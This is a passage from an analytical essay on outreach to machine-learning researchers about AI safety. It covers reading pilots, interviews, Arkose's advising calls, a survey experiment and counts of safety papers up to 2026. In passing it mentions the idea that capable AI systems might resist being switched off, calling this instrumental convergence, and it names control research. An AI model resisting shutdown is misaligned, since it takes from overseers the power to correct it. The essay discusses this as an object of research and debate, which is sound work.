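The tally also can't show which reading interested or annoyed anyone, because every participant worked through all eight. To separate the readings' effects, Gates and Burns would have needed to recruit many more people and assign them different readings. If one reading interests 10% of researchers and another interests 30%, a study would need about 62 people per reading, or nearly 500 for all eight, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

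## The advice for outreach and what later attempts showed

Gates and Burns still drew practical advice from the pilot. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* they wrote that materials effective altruists like "may not work well for ML researchers", and they asked for more texts that ML researchers write for each other, such as short technical primers on alignment, collections of problems that researchers could start on immediately, and published papers to forward to colleagues. An anonymous reader concluded more broadly that pushing the material that feels most natural to the community can backfire, and that winning researchers over means "considering their goals and tastes".

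The ratings support the general advice better than the specific requests. Participants preferred texts written for people like them, but none of the eight readings was a research paper or a list of open problems. The closest was Christiano's talk on research directions, which ranked sixth.

Gates's interviews from early 2022 provide better evidence for problem lists. Of 55 interviewees who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments, so the proportion among researchers in general is probably lower. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates made the request more precise by asking which existing papers a researcher from a particular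 subfield should read if they want to start an alignment project.

### Whether milder texts recruit people to the wrong work

The first commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that gentler introductions might persuade more researchers, but worried that those researchers would then work on topics less relevant to existential safety. The commenter hoped someone could find or write material that was both persuasive and direct about the most serious concerns.

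How much this matters depends on how far researchers need to think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment, which Gates called an ongoing debate. If someone can do valuable research on the inner workings of neural networks out of curiosity alone, a mild introduction loses little. But if the hard part is choosing problems that will still matter for much more capable systems, a researcher who has never thought about such systems will probably choose badly.

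Marius Hobbhahn described something close to what the commenter feared in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). Many of the academics he spoke to wanted to contribute, but they were often more interested in making their existing topic sound like AI safety than in changing it much. Hobbhahn admitted he had done this too, thought it an understandable response to academic incentives, and recommended pointing it out politely.

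The argument on LessWrong was about honesty. Kaj Sotala suggested starting with uncontroversial claims so that researchers would be more receptive later, and likened the approach to a type of propaganda. This alarmed another commenter, devansh, who said that arguments whose strength did not depend on being true should be burned "with fire". The method was "incredibly symmetric", devansh wrote, meaning that it would work just as well for people whose conclusions were false.

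Sotala replied that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and edited out the reference to propaganda. He said he would be happy if someone who thought AI posed no existential risk used the same method on him, starting with the points that made the most sense to him. If everyone did this, he expected the most truthful arguments to win. He was more worried about attempts to push people to a particular conclusion in one step. Someone who only suggests a topic leaves the other person free to think about it and decide the suggestion was mistaken.

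Sotala is right that a writer can choose where to start without deceiving anyone. His reply is weaker on omission, because a writer can say only true things and still hide their reason for writing. Researchers who take up a problem after reading about unreliable image classifiers might reasonably feel manipulated if they later learn that the person who sent the reading was mainly worried about human extinction. Sotala's own version avoids this as long as the more controversial argument eventually follows.

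The pilot's results also give writers less reason to hide the argument than this exchange might suggest. Bowman's essay and Gates's talk tied for second, even though Bowman wrote that advanced systems might escape human control and existential risk was one of the talk's main subjects. Gates wrote in the comments that they often recommended Bowman's essay first.

### Whether framing was the problem

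The Effective Altruism Forum reader who warned against treating the disagreement as a matter of framing also thought effective altruists should find out why knowledgeable researchers had different priorities, since the movement was committing a large share of its resources to AI safety. The reader found it "suspicious" that the movement gave AI researchers outside it so little intellectual credit.

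Gates did not find the disagreement suspicious, because the two groups probably had different goals. Gates wrote that even if the risk from AI was high, working on AI research would probably still be rational for someone with a selfish worldview. That could explain why researchers who accept the arguments carry on as before, but not why so many others reject them.

Gates's interviews provided much better material for answering that question. Interviewees were fairly evenly split on whether the argument about misaligned systems was valid, and on whether capable systems would resist being switched off. Those who disagreed often expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, or to catch them in testing before release. Someone writing a better-framed essay would still have to answer these predictions about technology and companies, and an ML researcher may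 know more about both than the person sending the essay.

Gates took the objections seriously. By early 2023 the Hub had published 83 of the 97 interview transcripts with the interviewees' permission, along with an interactive guide to common views and replies to some of the objections.

### What conversations achieved

In a conversation, Gates could find out which premise a researcher rejected and respond to it. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AI with very general abilities would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might, apparently after reconsidering. Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes, although Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

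In Gates's later follow-up, 42 of 82 interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 reported new actions at work. If the other 15 interviewees were all unaffected, the shares would be 43% and 12%. The 43% still looks better than the result of the pilot, after which 8 of 28 participants (29%) seemed interested in alignment. But the interviewees reported on themselves, while Gates judged the pilot participants. The interviewees were also the small minority who had accepted an invitation, and may have been unusually willing to reconsider their views.

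Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen and later chief executive of the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, had more varied conversations. He counted between 100 and 200 with academics, ranging from short chats to invited talks. Most were with doctoral students, some of whom he met while presenting a poster titled "AI safety introduction—questions welcome". He published his account in October 2022. Gates and Burns cited it as pointing towards the result they expected, so it partly overlaps with the thinking behind their advice.

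Hobbhahn found that academics took him less seriously if he began with existential risk, and were more interested if he began with a technical problem, such as how to understand what a neural network is doing. Offering a concrete option close to their current research helped most, such as studying how to design better rewards for someone working on reinforcement learning. Doctoral students and postdocs tended to dismiss blog posts but took papers seriously, even unreviewed preprints.

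That last observation is the best support for the request for papers. The pilot could not have produced it, because participants had agreed to read the texts for money. Its top-rated reading was a series of blog posts, but the ratings don't measure whether researchers would have chosen to read those posts unpaid. Hobbhahn's academics could ignore whatever he sent them, so they had to choose to read a text before its arguments could matter.

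Hobbhahn's experience differed from the pilot's results in one respect. He said it usually worked well to make the case for how deep learning could go wrong in as much detail as Cotra or Richard Ngo, but Cotra's essay came second to last in the pilot. He may have been thinking of a different, more technical text of hers. He was also a fellow ML researcher explaining the argument himself, so he could skip the story about the eight-year-old heir and answer questions as they came up.

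Even academics who agreed that AI safety was a big problem rarely changed what they did. They knew that moving into a small field with an uncertain reputation could hurt their publication records and job prospects. Hobbhahn eventually stopped trying to convince people. He instead tried to explain why some researchers worked on the problem, then showed academics a few realistic ways to start working on it. He thought this was worthwhile even if they never switched fields, since they would go on to review papers, teach students and influence funding.

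### Arkose

Gates planned to replace the Hub with a smaller organisation that would survey ML researchers and perhaps interview them. The new organisation became Arkose, which received $683,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in mid-2023. Its main service was one-to-one calls with experienced ML professionals. Gates held about two thirds of the first 223 calls before moving to an advisory role, and Victoria Brook took over as executive director.

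A typical call lasted 37 minutes, and only 4% of participants had more than one. The caller introduced catastrophic and existential risks from AI, then discussed research related to the participant's expertise, along with jobs and funding. Brook said she often found it useful to stress that AI safety was a serious field, with papers accepted at top conferences and funding for projects. Arkose also kept a list of important safety papers, which its advisers helped to choose. Arkose therefore did much of what Gates and Burns had recommended, but it still discussed the dangers of AI.

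Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people. Of the 52% who gave feedback immediately afterwards, 78% (about 126 people) said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The rate among all participants would be 41% if nobody who skipped the form had benefited, and 89% if all of them had.

Participants had selected themselves, or been selected, before they reached the form. Arkose invited between 200 and 500 professionals a week, with an overall response rate of 2.3%, even though it filtered its list of conference authors for those most likely to benefit. These invitations led to 179 of the 311 calls. Most of the remaining participants came through referrals or applied on their own, and they tended to know more about AI safety already. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached by direct email had no prior knowledge of AI safety, so the calls did reach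 newcomers, though only those willing to discuss the subject with a stranger.

The feedback question also records only whether people expect the call to speed them up, because they answer it before they have done anything. In its earlier funding application, when it had completed 223 calls, Arkose reported only 12 replies to a form it sent six months later. Five of those people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. That research is very close to the outcome Gates had wanted to count at the Hub, but 12 replies are too few to show much about how often it happened.

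Arkose estimated that running at its existing size cost about $1,000 per call. In 2025 it applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, failed to raise enough and closed. It had earlier written that several funders considered it close to their threshold, but by the end it said it had received very little feedback. When asked why funders had not been keener, its staff guessed that funders might fear that poor outreach would put senior researchers off the subject, which had also worried Gates in 2022. Because the funders' reasons are not known, the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

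### An experiment on beliefs

The interviews and the calls had no control group, so neither can show what similar researchers would have thought or done without them. In February 2025 Severin Field published an experiment that had one. Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

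Field assigned each participant at random to one of four short texts, which took less than five minutes to read:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which was also among the pilot's readings
- Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning about several technologies
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which Field chose for its vivid scenario set in the near future
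- a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, as a control that did not mention existential risk

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements included "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field based the statements on 42 of Gates's interviews, using the language model Claude to extract the most common objections, so the experiment tested beliefs that ML researchers had raised.

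The 87 people who continued past the reading rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. Afterwards, they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED control produced similar results.

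Even the best-received text therefore had no measurable effect on beliefs, but Field's experiment was too small to rule out a useful one. Dividing 87 people among four texts leaves about 22 for each. If a participant's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.7, a text would have needed to move beliefs about 0.8 points further than the control to have an 80% chance of producing a significant difference, which very few five-minute readings could do. Agreement with one statement also couldn't rise much, since 77% of participants already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

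Field favoured a different explanation for scepticism, that many experts don't know basic AI safety concepts. Almost two thirds had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the concept better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

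The correlation may partly reflect who was in the sample. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried about the risk, so including them would produce a correlation even if learning the term had no effect on anyone. People who are already worried are also more likely to look up the literature. A fairer test would teach the concept to a random half of the participants and later ask all of them about their beliefs.

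### How the audience has changed

Gates and Burns sampled from researchers with papers accepted in 2021, when AI safety was a tiny part of the three conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) gives counts for every year since 2019, based on a language model that read the title and abstract of each accepted paper. The figures from 2021 onwards are:

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
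|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. The analysis found a link to one of them in 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available. It probably missed about a tenth of such links, but including them would raise the share only slightly.

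Academics also describe a change in attitudes. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their old suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. ML researchers who receive an introductory essay today are much more likely to have colleagues who publish on safety, so the pilot's results may be a poor guide to their reactions.

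The count depends on a broad definition of safety. Nearly three quarters of the papers from 2019 to 2026 concern interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only nine concern control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. The analysis does not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because its authors found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree about it. It therefore can't confirm the fear that gentle introductions would lead people to less relevant topics, though the commenter who raised it might see the figures as confirmation.

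The readings should not be credited with this growth. Russell's essay dates from 2014 and Christiano's talk from 2019, yet safety's share was only 1.0% in 2022. It rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made capable language models widely familiar and many leading AI scientists had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction. Companies also need alignment training to make their chatbots useful, so a researcher can publish on it without having any view about catastrophe. The analysis covers what researchers published and who supported them, not what they had read, so it cannot show whether Steinhardt or Cotra influenced any of the 999 papers from 2026.
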